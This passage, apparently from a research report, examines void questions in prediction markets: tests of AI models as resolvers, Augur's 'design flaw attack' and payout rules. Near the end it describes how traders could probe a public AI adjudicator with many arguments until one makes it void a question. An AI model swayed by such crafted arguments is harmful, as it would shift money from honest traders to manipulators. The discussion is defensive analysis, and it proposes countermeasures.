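Neither article gives a separate accuracy for 50-50, so the figures don't show whether the bot has ever correctly identified a void question or how often it has called a valid one void. Leaving out both 50-50 and Too Early raises the score partly by removing the void questions.

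### Agreement with UMA's voters

Wen and colleagues tested whether language models would rule the same way as UMA on disputed questions. Of the 558 disputed events they found on Polymarket, they kept the 259 that reached a final outcome. Five models answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
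| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The prompt told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. An instruction doesn't block later sources as a filter would, so some models may have read reports that gave the outcome. The questions may also have been easier than "disputed" suggests. UMA reports that most disputes are about timing. If that was true of these questions, many would have had an obvious answer by the time they settled.

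Even perfect agreement with UMA would not show that a model was right. UMA's voters settled the market on Zelensky's suit as No, so a model that answered Yes would be marked wrong, however good its reasons. The voters also do best by siding with the majority, and some of them have money on the outcome. Gensyn cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026 that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket trading accounts. The investigation also found more than 300 disputes in one year where a voter held a position in the disputed market. A model that agrees with these voters may be reading the rules well or just predicting how they vote.

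The results are even less informative about void questions, because Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the 259 questions ended 50-50. DeepSeek disagreed with UMA on 27 questions. If 27 questions had ended 50-50 and the model had answered Yes or No to all of them, it would have the same score as a model that handled void questions well and made 27 ordinary mistakes. It would be useful to have independent readers review the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model.

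### Can a model spot a bad question in advance?

In their second test, Wen and colleagues measured whether models could predict from a question's rules that it would lead to a dispute. They used 549 disputed events and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. The models saw the rules, the dates and 12 worked examples. Claude was the most accurate, at 57.01%, followed by DeepSeek at 54.10%, Qwen at 47.31% and GPT-4o at 39.98%.

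Claude flagged 34% of the disputed events and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. Disputes are much rarer on Polymarket, where they occur in about 40 of every 10,000 events, than in this test. At the same rates, Claude would flag about 2,000 of 10,000 events, and only 13 or 14 of those would end in a dispute.

Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from later events, such as conflicting reports, rather than from unclear rules. That is plausible, but reversing all of GPT-4o's answers would have produced a score of 60%, higher than any of the models achieved, so the text seems to contain some information that the models misread. One possible explanation is that question writers draft longer and more careful rules for contentious subjects, which would make the most disputed questions look the safest.

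Disputes are also an unreliable sign that a question is defective. Someone can dispute a proposal on a clear question because it was submitted a day early, and a badly worded question can settle without a dispute because every reading happens to give the same answer. An operator who wants to find defects in advance should therefore ask a model to describe facts that would make two readings give different answers, not to predict whether traders will complain.

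Bosse and colleagues screened their questions for defects. One AI agent rated each question for ambiguity, another judged whether an AI could resolve it, and a question needed the top rating on both to pass. After these checks, others, and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 candidates remained. Outside forecasters then rated 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

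When an expert later resolved a separate sample of 100, only 3 needed annulling. The samples are small, but we would expect a gap in this direction if some flaws never matter. From the sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The lower rate suggests that screening helps, but they did not resolve the rejected candidates, so nobody knows how many bad or good questions it removed.

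### Three models that had to say Yes or No

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether several models together settle questions better than one, using 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. For each question, three models received the same evidence, up to ten web sources dated no later than a day after the market resolved. Two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The paper calls the third GPT-5 Nano in its text and GPT-4o in its results tables, so it is unclear which model produced the third set of answers.

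| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by each model's confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a round of debate | 76.11% |

The models tended to fail on the same questions. Llama was also wrong on 77% of the questions DeepSeek got wrong. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time.

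The debate method got about 81 fewer questions right than the plain majority vote, and most of that loss must have arisen before the models exchanged arguments. During the debate, the models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times from right to wrong and 43 times from wrong to right. Kota attributes the poor result to persuasion, in which a confident model talks another out of the right answer, but the paper's counts don't support this as the main cause. The debate's first round used a different prompt from the plain vote, which may explain more of the gap.

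Agreement between the models was a better guide to accuracy.

| Models' answers | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.87% |
| All agreed, with lower average confidence | 415 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.82% |

Kota suggests settling the first group, 47% of the questions, automatically and escalating the rest to humans. The confidence threshold was the median confidence on these same questions, and Kota didn't test it on new ones. An operator would need a separate sample and a safety margin, as in Jung and colleagues' method, before relying on the 97.87% figure.

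The experiment could not measure voiding because the models had to answer Yes or No, and were instructed in the prompt to use their best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous. A tie, which could happen only if one model failed to respond, became No. A model that noticed a defective question could have mentioned the defect in its reasoning, but its answer would still have been scored against the recorded outcome, which was Yes or No for every question in the data.

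Kota's examples of errors suggest that such a system would answer No to a void question. One question asked whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level by the end of 2025. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered No, with explanations that forecasts don't prove anything. On another question, the sources did not mention that the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, and the models again all answered No.

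Now suppose the same models receive the Austin question after the board has appointed nobody. They would find no report that a new chief executive had moved the office, and would probably agree on No with high confidence. That answer is correct if No also covers the case where there is no new chief executive. If the rules make the question void instead, Kota's policy would settle it wrongly without any human seeing it. Disagreement between models can reveal a close call, but it can't reveal an assumption they all share. Questions about companies were also among the hardest in the test, and the weighted vote was only 58% accurate on 50 of them.

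Kota proposes letting models abstain in future versions, so that if two abstained and one answered Yes, the question would go to a human. This would help with the S&P question, where the models could detect that their evidence was inadequate. It would help less with the question about the missing chief executive, unless the models could also report a false presupposition. Kota describes the Optimistic Truth Bot's Too Early label as a principled form of abstention, but the label makes a claim about timing. The paper gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and about 78% in another. Both figures appear in UMA's article of 3 June.

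### How void questions drop out of the tests

Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports a larger test with a single model. GPT-4o rewrote each question with explicit dates, gathered web pages and extracted an answer. Its answers matched 89.3% of 1,660 recorded Polymarket outcomes, including 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics. Chainlink counted only exact matches and did not report 50-50 outcomes separately.

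The test included only markets with more than $100,000 in trades. Kota points out that such markets get more news coverage, and that Chainlink did not rule out GPT-4o having seen some of the outcomes in training. Many of the errors involved time, such as miscounting how often someone had posted about a subject in a given month. Such a miscount is a failure of evidence or reasoning on a valid question, so a void ruling would be the wrong response.

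Researchers can also remove void questions before a test begins. Gu and colleagues, who dropped the Kalshi market on the top AI model, attribute such contracts to prediction markets being new and expect them to disappear as the exchanges mature. They also left out questions about whether a person will say a certain word, because language models do worse on them. Both decisions make sense for a trading experiment, but a system that does well on the remaining questions may still fail on the excluded ones. Metaculus's 8% is a reason to doubt that void questions will disappear on their own, since the platform has human editors and has been writing rules for annulment since at least 2023.

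"Too Early" has a similar problem. A test that uses settled markets asks its questions after the answer is available, so "Too Early" is never correct. To score it properly, a researcher would have to know when each question first became answerable. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) reconstructed the oracle's records for 185,550 Polymarket questions, including the times of proposals, disputes and settlements. The paper did not measure when sufficient evidence appeared or when the rules first allowed an answer.

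### The one test that counted annulments

Of these tests, only the one by Bosse and colleagues let the AI annul questions and checked whether it did so correctly. The expert would have annulled three questions in the sample. The AI annulled one of them and ruled Yes or No on the other two, and those two rulings were half of its four errors. With only three such questions, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

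Results on the full set of 1,499 questions also suggest that the system annulled too rarely. It annulled 5, while the expert's sample implies that between 16 and 126 should have been annulled. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, which received only the questions on which the three Gemini 3 Pro agents disagreed. If the Gemini agents all gave the same answer to a void question, it never reached Opus 4.5, the only model that annulled any.

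Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the rules permit the source. One question asked whether a US government web page would list any new road-safety grants between October and December 2025. Gemini looked at the page in January, saw a "last updated" date from within the period, and ruled on the question. With one prompt, Opus 4.5 recognised that the current page could not show what had been there earlier. With another, it found archived copies from the right dates and answered the question.

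The question was therefore valid, and annulling it would have been a mistake. A model may report that nobody can verify an answer when it has only failed to do so with the sources it tried. Before a system voids a question for lack of evidence, it should have to list the sources it checked, so that a reviewer can try others. But human review takes time. Even with help from AI, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question.

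### Fixing the model and the prompt in advance

Another proposal is to choose the AI judge before trading starts. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall suggests that whoever creates a market should record the exact model version and prompt on the blockchain, where traders can inspect them before they buy. When the market ends, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would determine who gets paid. Hall argues that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders can allow for its known tendencies.

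Testing the chosen model could prevent some void rulings. A trader could give it an invented case in which half of the office moves, and see how it rules. If it reliably follows the official filings, traders can treat that habit like a written rule for which reading of the question takes priority. But traders can test only the failures they think of, and perhaps nobody who wrote or traded the Austin question thought of Minnesota.

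The approach also depends on the model giving the same answer each time. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on only 64% of the disputed questions, compared with 96% for Qwen Max. In Yang and Wang's experiments, Opus 5's results changed sharply within about a day under the same model name. Gensyn's version of the proposal commits to the prompt and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This is a stronger guarantee than a version name, but the company that owns a commercial model may not release its weights.

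A fixed prompt also conflicts with Polymarket's practice of clarifying its rules. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, most published after the oracle request existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. If the prompt excluded later clarifications, the model would have to rule on wording that the creator had already corrected, but if it included them, the creator could influence the verdict after people had bet. The prompt could state in advance which clarifications count, for example only those that choose between possible readings of the existing wording and are published before the event.

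Hall's proposal does not include a void verdict. If the prompt allows only Yes or No, the model will rule on every defective question, and traders will know this. Some may prefer that certainty, but a prompt can just as easily define when a question is void and require the model to name the defect. Traders could test that option in advance too.

Gensyn would let token holders overturn the AI's answer, but only with a large majority. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability ε and overturning its answer takes a share α of the votes. An attacker who wants a false outcome needs α of the votes to overturn a correct answer, or slightly more than 1 − α to stop others from correcting a wrong one. Gensyn measures the system's vulnerability as the larger of (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα. The best threshold is α = 1 − ε, where the two are equal. For an AI that errs 5% of the time, overturning an answer should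 therefore take 95% of the votes.

That threshold would work poorly for void questions. An AI that can answer only Yes or No gets every void question wrong, whatever its average error rate. With a threshold of 95%, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could block a void ruling that all the other voters supported. Gensyn also suggests varying the threshold with the AI's confidence, but a model can be very confident about a question that has no answer. Gensyn leaves ambiguous wording to the people who draft contracts, and treats what counts as a right answer in cases like Zelensky's suit as an open question.

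## How does the payout on a void question change what people do?

Voters who can force or block a void ruling have a reason to do so if they would profit from it, which depends on how much the platform pays per share when a question is void. That payout also affects prices long before any ruling, because traders who expect a void ruling take the payout into account.

### Four payout rules and their prices

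Let p be the chance that the Austin question settles as Yes if it is valid, q the chance that the adjudicator voids it, and v the amount a Yes share pays if it is voided. Ignoring fees and delays, the fair price of a Yes share is its average payout, (1 − q)p + qv. Each rule sets v differently.

- **Split payout.** In a two-way market v is 50 cents, so the fair price is (1 − q)p + q/2.
- **Refund.** Here v is whatever the trader paid. Call that c. Then c = (1 − q)p + qc, which simplifies to c = p. The risk of a void ruling drops out of the price, as it does in de Finetti's called-off bet.
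- **Last-price settlement.** Under this rule, which Kalshi has used, v is the last price at which the share traded. If that price is honest, meaning equal to p, the fair price is also p.
- **Tradable Invalid share.** Traders can buy a third share, which pays $1 if the adjudicator voids the question. Yes and No shares then pay nothing, so a Yes share is worth (1 − q)p and an Invalid share is worth q.

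Suppose the office has a 5% chance of moving and the question has a 50% chance of being void.

| Rule | Yes | No | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split payout | 27.5 cents | 72.5 cents | – |
| Refund | 5 cents | 95 cents | – |
| Last price, if honest | 5 cents | 95 cents | – |
| Tradable Invalid share | 2.5 cents | 47.5 cents | 50 cents |

With a split payout, Yes trades at 27.5 cents, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will think the move more than five times as likely as it is. They can't correct for this, because a valid question with a 27.5% chance of Yes would have the same price. An Invalid share lets them work out the right figure. If Invalid trades at 50 cents, that leaves 50 cents for Yes and No together, and the Yes price of 2.5 cents is 5% of that, which is the chance of the move.

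Traders can also buy Invalid shares to get their money back if the question is void. In this example, one Yes share costs 2.5 cents, and so does a twentieth of an Invalid share. The twentieth then pays 5 cents if the question is void, which is what the trader spent on both. But she will only think to do this if she knows the question might be void.

Last-price settlement has a different weakness: traders can move the last price. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 Yes shares in a question that has a 90% chance of being void, and he bids the price up from 5 to 35 cents just before trading stops. This adds 10,000 × 0.9 × $0.30 = $2,700 to the expected value of his shares. The extra shares he buys at 35 cents will probably pay 35 cents, so he loses only about 3 cents on each, on average. He expects to profit if he can move the price by buying fewer than 90,000 shares.

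Traders already seem to do something similar with Bitcoin. According to SMU, a university in Singapore, its finance professor Shihao Yu and researchers at Stanford found bursts of Bitcoin trading in the final seconds before Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts settled. Their working paper estimated that about $1.28 million had shifted from ordinary participants to more sophisticated traders. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, points out that this kind of attack leaves the oracle untouched. The Bitcoin contracts depend on the price of Bitcoin, which is much harder to move than the price of a share in a small market. A platform could reduce the problem by paying an average price from before anyone doubted the question.

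### How Augur paid people to write bad questions

The split payout did its best-known damage on Augur, a prediction market that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in 2018. Anyone could create a market, and holders of Augur's token, REP, then reported the outcome. They could report "Invalid" if the wording was ambiguous or subjective or if no listed outcome was correct. *Augur*, the platform's white paper (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2018), set an equal payout for every outcome in that case, so each side of a two-way market received half the pot and each outcome of a three-way market received a third.

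If a void question pays 50 cents a share, its author can profit by planting a defect. Suppose he buys Yes shares at 5 cents, a fair price for a valid question with a 5% chance of Yes. He knows the question has a 90% chance of being void, and the other traders don't. His shares are worth 0.1 × $0.05 + 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.455 each, about nine times what he paid. The 40.5 cents he gains on average per share comes from whoever bought No at 95 cents.

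The research arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance called this a "design flaw attack" and described a market from 2019 on the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, at the end of March. Traders could choose a price above $1,000, between $100 and $1,000, or below $100. The description referred to the end of 31 March in UTC, but the market expired several hours earlier, which was grounds for reporting it as Invalid. According to Binance, the attack worked like this:

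1. The attacker creates a market with one outcome that looks nearly certain and at least one that looks absurd.
2. He trades with himself through several accounts, so that the market appears busy and rises in the listings.
3. He offers shares in the likely outcome at a price that looks like a bargain but is well above a third of the pot.
4. He waits for the REP holders to rule the market Invalid, which pays him a third of the pot for the outcomes nobody believed in.

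CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers “design flaw attack” for Augur prediction markets* (2019) calculated that a void ruling would bring a gain of 65% on the two unlikely outcomes and a loss of 46% on the likely one. Those figures imply prices of about 20 cents on the dollar for each unlikely outcome and 62 cents for the likely one. If traders were sure that ether would stay between $100 and $1,000, the 62-cent price implies that they put the chance of a void market at nearly 60%. Some traders had clearly noticed the defect, but a newcomer who hadn't would have seen a nearly certain outcome priced at only 62 cents.

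Joey Krug, one of Augur's founders, said that one person had created almost all of these markets. He told BreakerMag (*Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam*, 2019) that, as he recalled, about 95% of the misleading markets relied on mismatched dates. The suspected culprit had also asked on Reddit why people were still making offers in a market that was "clearly invalid". Posting this could have been profitable, because under a split payout, anyone who holds the cheap side gains when other traders start to expect a void ruling.

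The trick didn't always work. One market, with more than $2 million in volume, was on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 elections. Its wording was vague and its end date fell after the vote but before the new House took over, yet the REP holders settled it for the Democrats. CryptoSlate took this as a sign that they could deal with trick questions, which is reasonable. But nobody could be sure beforehand whether they would follow a question's literal wording or its evident intent, and that doubt was enough to move prices.

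*Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by members of Augur's community, argues that REP holders should apply the written rules even to an obvious scam, because traders can allow for an oracle's quirks if it is predictable, and swindlers will adapt to any new guideline. The white paper, however, advises REP holders to coordinate and report a market as Invalid if its author names his own website as the source and then changes what it reports. If that author holds cheap Yes shares, he would receive a dollar a share if REP holders followed his website, 50 cents if they voided the market, and nothing if they ruled on what really happened.

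### Making authors pay a deposit

Augur's defence from the start was a validity bond, a deposit that each market's author had to post and lost if the market turned out to be Invalid. The bond was supposed to rise whenever too many markets were Invalid. Brave New Coin's *Augur scam highlights ‘code is law’ vulnerability of prediction markets* (2019) quotes tweets in which Krug said that Augur aimed for 1% of markets to be Invalid but the actual figure was 10%, because a bug kept the bond too low. Fixing the bug required new contracts, which the developers didn't want to rush.

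The version 2 white paper, a revision of *Augur* (2015), specifies a bond that starts at its minimum of 0.01 ether and that the software adjusts weekly. The bond rises, at most doubling, if the share of settled markets that were Invalid was above the 1% target, and falls by at most half if the share was below it.

Even without the bug, such a bond is a weak deterrent, because it depends on how many markets are void, not on how much an author can gain from one. If the author in the earlier example buys 10,000 shares, his average gain is $4,050. He has a 90% chance of losing the bond, so it would have to be more than $4,500 to make the attack unprofitable. Every honest author would then have to lock up $4,500 too, and one whose question had a 2% chance of being void by accident would lose $90 on average. Few people would write questions on those terms unless the platform paid them well.

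Binance noticed this too, and complained that the bond did not grow with the market. An author can't know in advance how much people will bet on a question, but a platform could limit the bets to some multiple of the bond and let the author raise the limit by adding to the bond. Binance also proposed that REP holders stake tokens on the soundness of a question before trading opened, which would give somebody other than the author a reason to read it closely.

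### Letting traders bet on Invalid

The larger change in version 2, which Augur launched in July 2020, was the tradable Invalid share. According to Augur's *Trading FAQ*, if a market is Invalid, each Invalid share pays 1 DAI, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and all other shares pay nothing. An author who buys cheap Yes shares in his own defective market now loses his money if the market is ruled Invalid, as does anyone else holding Yes or No shares. The revised white paper still contains the old sentence about paying every outcome equally.

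He can still buy Invalid shares instead. If other traders think the question is sound and sell them to him at 2 cents, a void ruling pays him fifty times his stake, far more than he could make under the old rule. But he has to bid for them in public. The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019) quotes Augur as explaining that steady bids above 0.2 for Invalid would suggest a more than 20% risk of a void ruling, and advising cautious users to avoid such markets. Augur's website could also use those bids to filter suspect markets out of its listings. The Block's *The new Augur promises to be faster and simpler* (2020) describes the Invalid share both as a warning to others and as a way for traders to limit their own losses.

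Traders who ignore the warning are worse off than before. In the ether market, someone who paid 62 cents for the likely outcome would have lost about 28 cents after a void ruling under the old rule, but would lose all 62 under the new one.

The best evidence on how Invalid shares worked comes from the market on whether Donald Trump would win the 2020 US presidential election. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote on HackerNoon that he accumulated more than 367,000 shares that would pay if Trump lost and made a profit of $56,803. He also held Invalid shares in case the REP holders voided the market. Invalid shares never cost more than about 2 cents, even while Trump was contesting the result. Buterin concluded that traders did not seriously fear an attack on the oracle, because anyone who did could have bought Invalid shares for a possible fifty-fold return.

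That conclusion needs some caution, because prices in the same market could stay wrong for weeks. For more than a month after the election, shares that paid if Trump lost cost only about 85 cents, although it was increasingly clear that he had lost. Buterin attributes this partly to the cost of locking up money. When a price near $0 or $1 is slightly wrong, traders have to tie up nearly a dollar to earn a few cents by correcting it, so few of them bother. Invalid could therefore have cost 2 cents even if the true risk of a void ruling had been a tenth of 1%. A low price for Invalid is reassuring, but nobody can tell from it whether the risk is 2% or practically zero.

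Augur also gave its voters a long list of grounds for ruling a market Invalid. One is that the question relies on a particular source that its title doesn't name, even if the detailed rules do. Another is that a sports team is in the wrong league. These grounds are easy to check, which makes rulings more predictable, but they void answerable questions and give a dishonest author more defects to choose from. Augur has since changed direction. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports that Augur's new project is an oracle meant to serve other prediction markets instead of competing with them.

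### Why not just refund everyone?

A refund would have given the swindler on Augur only what he had paid. Peterson and colleagues wanted to reverse trades, but they explained that Augur couldn't do this because its shares were tokens that people could sell directly to one another.

1. Alice puts 100 ether into the pot and receives 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares.
2. She sells the No shares to Bob for 30 ether, so her Yes shares have cost her 70.
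3. Bob sells the No shares to Carol for 50 ether and leaves with a profit of 20.

If the market is now void, Alice should get back 70 ether and Carol 50, which makes 120, but the pot holds only 100. The missing 20 is Bob's profit, which nobody can take back from him.

Binance disagreed that refunds were impossible and suggested an "original buyer warranty", under which a trader who still held all her shares could use the public record of her purchase to claim her money back. But a record of what Carol paid doesn't replace the ether that Bob took away. A platform that holds its customers' accounts can reverse Bob's trade if he hasn't withdrawn the money. Otherwise, the platform or the remaining traders have to cover the shortfall.

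In *ZIP-9*, a design proposal for the prediction-market platform Zeitgeist, Kliemann ran into the same obstacle in a different way. He called a full refund the cleanest approach and considered providing it through Invalid shares, which traders receive with every purchase but can't trade. Suppose Alice spends $5 on outcome A. The system creates five shares of every kind, including Invalid, and swaps the ones she doesn't want for more of A. If A's price rises and she wants to sell, she can turn shares back into dollars only in complete sets. Each set needs an Invalid share and she has only five, so she can recover her $5 but can't take any profit until the market settles. A platform can therefore guarantee everyone a refund only if it stops traders from taking profits early.

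Making the Invalid shares tradable would remove that problem but create others. Zeitgeist uses an automated market maker, a program that sets prices from a pool of shares. The price of Invalid would have to start very low, so the pool would have to hold a great many Invalid shares, which ties up money. Every buyer would also have to decide whether to keep her Invalid shares as insurance or sell them to make a slightly larger bet.

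Kliemann therefore recommended fixing in advance what each share pays after an invalid resolution, with the amounts adding up to one dollar. The payouts could be equal, as in Augur's first version, or follow the market's opening odds. Using the opening odds offers some protection against planted defects. If the Austin market opens with Yes at 5%, each Yes share pays 5 cents after a void ruling, so an author who bought at 5 cents gains nothing. The protection weakens as the price moves away from the opening odds. If the market had opened at 50% and fallen to 5% by June, a Yes share bought for 5 cents would pay 50 cents, the same as under equal payouts. The author might also be able to choose misleading opening odds.

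Kliemann considered letting the oracle choose the payout amounts at the end, based on what had happened by then, but expected this to cause massive problems in disputes. Traders could then argue over the exact payout as well as whether the question was void.

Some newer platforms keep the equal split but call it a refund. CalledIt's *Invalid Markets* promises refunds to all participants and values each share at 0.50 of a dollar-pegged token, but it also states that some people may get back less than they spent.

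### When does a dispute pay?

A trader doesn't have to write a defective question to profit from a void ruling. He can also argue that somebody else's question is defective. Suppose he holds N Yes shares in the Austin market, and a proposer has submitted No to UMA. If the answer stands, his shares are worthless. He can dispute it by posting the usual $750 bond. Let s be the chance that the dispute ends in a void ruling, which would pay him 50 cents a share and return his bond. Otherwise he loses the bond. If we ignore rewards for successful disputes and the chance of a Yes ruling, disputing pays when

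s × 0.5N > (1 − s) × 750.

With a 10% chance of success, he needs more than 13,500 shares. With a 1% chance he needs 148,500, a large but not impossible holding in a market worth millions. If he has to post the bond for both disputes that Polymarket requires before a vote, he needs twice as many shares.

He might do this even if he never believed in Yes. Once it is obvious that the office is still in Chicago, he might buy 20,000 Yes shares for a cent each. With a 10% chance of a void ruling, he would receive $1,000 on average from the shares. He paid $200 for them and would lose $675 on average from the bond, so his average profit would be $125.

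The payout rule determines who has this incentive. The table assumes a 10% chance of a void ruling and shares that will be worthless without one.

| What the trader holds | Gain per share from a void ruling | Shares needed to justify a $750 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Any losing share, with a split payout | 50 cents | 13,500 |
| A share bought at 5 cents, with a refund | 5 cents | 135,000 |
| A share bought at 80 cents, with a refund | 80 cents | About 8,400 |
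| A Yes share, where Invalid is tradable | Nothing | Never worthwhile |
| An Invalid share | $1 | 6,750 |

A refund therefore gives people who bought long shots less reason to dispute than a split payout does, but gives those who backed a losing favourite more. If everyone had expected the office to move and it didn't, thousands of traders who paid 80 cents would have a reason to dispute the definition of "move". With invalid shares, ordinary losers gain nothing from a void ruling, so only people who bet on the question being invalid have a reason to seek one.

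Even a failed dispute can be profitable if it raises the price for long enough to sell. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counted 2,358 disputed markets on Polymarket, less than 1% of those that UMA had settled. Trading continued after the dispute in nearly all of them, and the median time to the next trade was about an hour. A disputer who is certain to lose his $750 bond still makes money if news of the dispute lets him sell 20,000 shares for 5 cents more each than before.

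Augur tried to discourage weak disputes by requiring a larger stake each time. In its first version, a disputer earned a 50% return if the market finally settled his way and lost his stake if it didn't. Someone with no shares in the market should therefore dispute only if he is at least two-thirds sure of winning. (Version 2 cut the return to 40%, which raises the figure to about 71%.) If two camps kept overturning each other's answers, the required stakes were 2, 3, 6 and then 12 times the stake on the original report, and went on doubling. When a stake reached 2.5% of all REP tokens, REP split into a separate version for each answer, and holders had to choose one. Augur's designers expected nobody to trade on a version of the platform whose voters had lied, so tokens that backed a false answer would become worthless.

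That threat depends on one answer being plainly true. Peterson and colleagues conceded that if people honestly disagree about how a market should settle, more than one version of the token could keep some value. So the system puts the least pressure on voters in the disputes where a void ruling is a serious possibility.

### Platforms and voters

Platforms have a financial interest too. Augur charged its fees as a percentage of what it paid out, and a split payout distributes the same total as a Yes or No, so a void ruling cost it nothing directly. A platform that returns every trader's money, including the fees, earns nothing from a void market, so it has a reason to find an answer even where there is none. Both kinds of platform lose customers in the long run if many markets are void. Brave New Coin argued that this gives centralised betting companies a reason to check the wording before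 they accept a bet, a job nobody had on Augur.

Augur's token holders had mixed incentives. They shared a small reward whenever a market was void, because the forfeited validity bond went into their fee pool. Binance also worried that controversy could push up the price of REP, Augur's token, for a while, since people need tokens to fight a dispute, even as it drove traders away.

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two conditions for safe settlement. Voters must not be able to profit from causing a wrong settlement, including through their own bets, and honest voters must earn enough to make checking the evidence worthwhile. Void rulings make both conditions harder to meet. A voter who holds cheap shares gains from a wrong void ruling as well as from a wrong Yes. A voter checking whether a question is defective has to study the rules and compare readings, usually for the same reward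 as one who looks up a score.

Oracle designers have mostly worried about attackers who buy votes. Kota explains that UMA's security rests on the idea that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than the attacker could gain. But a trader who wants a void ruling on an arguable question may not need to buy tokens, because he can try to persuade the people who hold them. Persuasion is easier if only a few holders decide the vote, a possibility that Wen and colleagues also raise.

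UMA takes part of the minority's stake, so a void ruling is safe for voters only when they expect the others to choose it. An official who decides alone, such as an exchange's employee, will void too many questions if his employer punishes only spectacular mistakes. Suppose a valid market has a million Yes shares and a million No shares, and the official is 60% sure of Yes. If he rules Yes, there is a 40% chance that he gives $1 million to the wrong side, which is $400,000 on average. If he voids the question and splits the payout, he is certain to give the wrong side $500,000. The void ruling is worse for traders on average, but nobody loses a full dollar a share because of it, and the official never has to defend a claim about what happened.

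### An adjudicator with nothing to lose

An AI adjudicator holds no shares and has no job to protect, so it lacks the motives of a voter with a hidden bet or a nervous official, though its operator may have both. For the same reason, bonds and penalties can't discipline the AI itself. An operator could post a bond on its behalf, but the operator would then have a financial stake in whether anyone overturns the ruling.

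The greater difficulty is that traders can practise on an AI adjudicator. Someone who wants UMA's voters to void a question gets one attempt and risks a bond. If the adjudicator is a public model with a known prompt, a trader can test arguments on their own copy for a few cents each. Suppose each new argument has a 1% chance of getting the model to rule the question void. After 300 attempts, the trader has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. If the model rules the same way in the real dispute, the trader's chance of success rises from 1% to 95%, and the number of shares needed to justify a $750 bond drops from 148,500 to about 80.

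A question's author can do the same before trading opens. He can reword it until it looks sound to people but the model calls it void, then buy whichever shares the void rule favours. He no longer has to guess how token holders will interpret a mismatched date.

A platform can keep its adjudicator predictable and still reduce the danger by controlling what the AI reads. The AI could rule from the question, its rules and independent sources, without seeing arguments from people who hold shares. If the platform allows arguments, it could give the other side a chance to reply before the AI rules. Neither step would stop an author who has hidden a defect in the question, so the platform should run the adjudicator on many invented outcomes before listing a question, and send the draft back if any plausible one leads to a void ruling.

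A less tempting payout would help as well. An argument that persuades the model is worth 45 cents a share to someone who bought at 5 cents under a split payout, and nothing under a refund. (A trader who bought at 80 cents would still be glad to have it.)

### Can traders simply price it in?

In August 2024, a disputed Polymarket question about Venezuela's presidential election prompted an online forum post, *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024), which called for much clearer wording. One commenter replied that it seemed fine for about 5% of markets to end in dispute, since most settle neatly and traders can allow for the rest in their prices.

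The author answered with an imaginary security that has a 95% chance of tracking Google's share price and a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. It would have a market price, but if that price fell by 10%, nobody would know whether Google was in trouble or its chief executive was going bald. The commenter thought this was normal, because share prices often move for reasons that have little to do with the company. Another participant thought 5% was too high. Based on three to ten ambiguous cases a year among more than 1,000 Polymarket markets, this participant estimated the true figure at between 0.3% and 1%.

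The split-payout formula supports the relaxed view for average prices. A 1% risk of a void ruling raises the price of a 5-cent share to 5.45 cents, and a 5% risk raises it to 7.25 cents. The more recent count, which found disputes in under 1% of markets, also favours the lower estimate, especially as most disputes don't end in a void ruling.

But some questions carry more risk than others. The post's author argued that ambiguity is most common in controversial events, where people most need a source they can trust. The disputed events that Wen and colleagues found were only 0.4% of the total but may have drawn nearly 2% of all the money wagered on Polymarket. Questions about AI may be ambiguous much more often than average. One participant guessed, from personal impression, that a third of those on Metaculus and two-thirds of those on Manifold, another forecasting site, were significantly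 ambiguous, for instance because they didn't say whether a model could search the web during a test.

The two sides also disagreed about arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between markets. Suppose one platform sells Yes on the Austin question for 70 cents and another sells No for 20. A trader who buys both pays 90 cents and collects a dollar whatever happens, and such trades help bring the platforms' prices closer together. If the first platform voids the question and refunds her 70 cents, she is left with only the No share and loses 20 cents if the office moves. A refund is therefore harmless to someone who made a single bet but can hurt someone who offset a bet on one platform with a bet on another.

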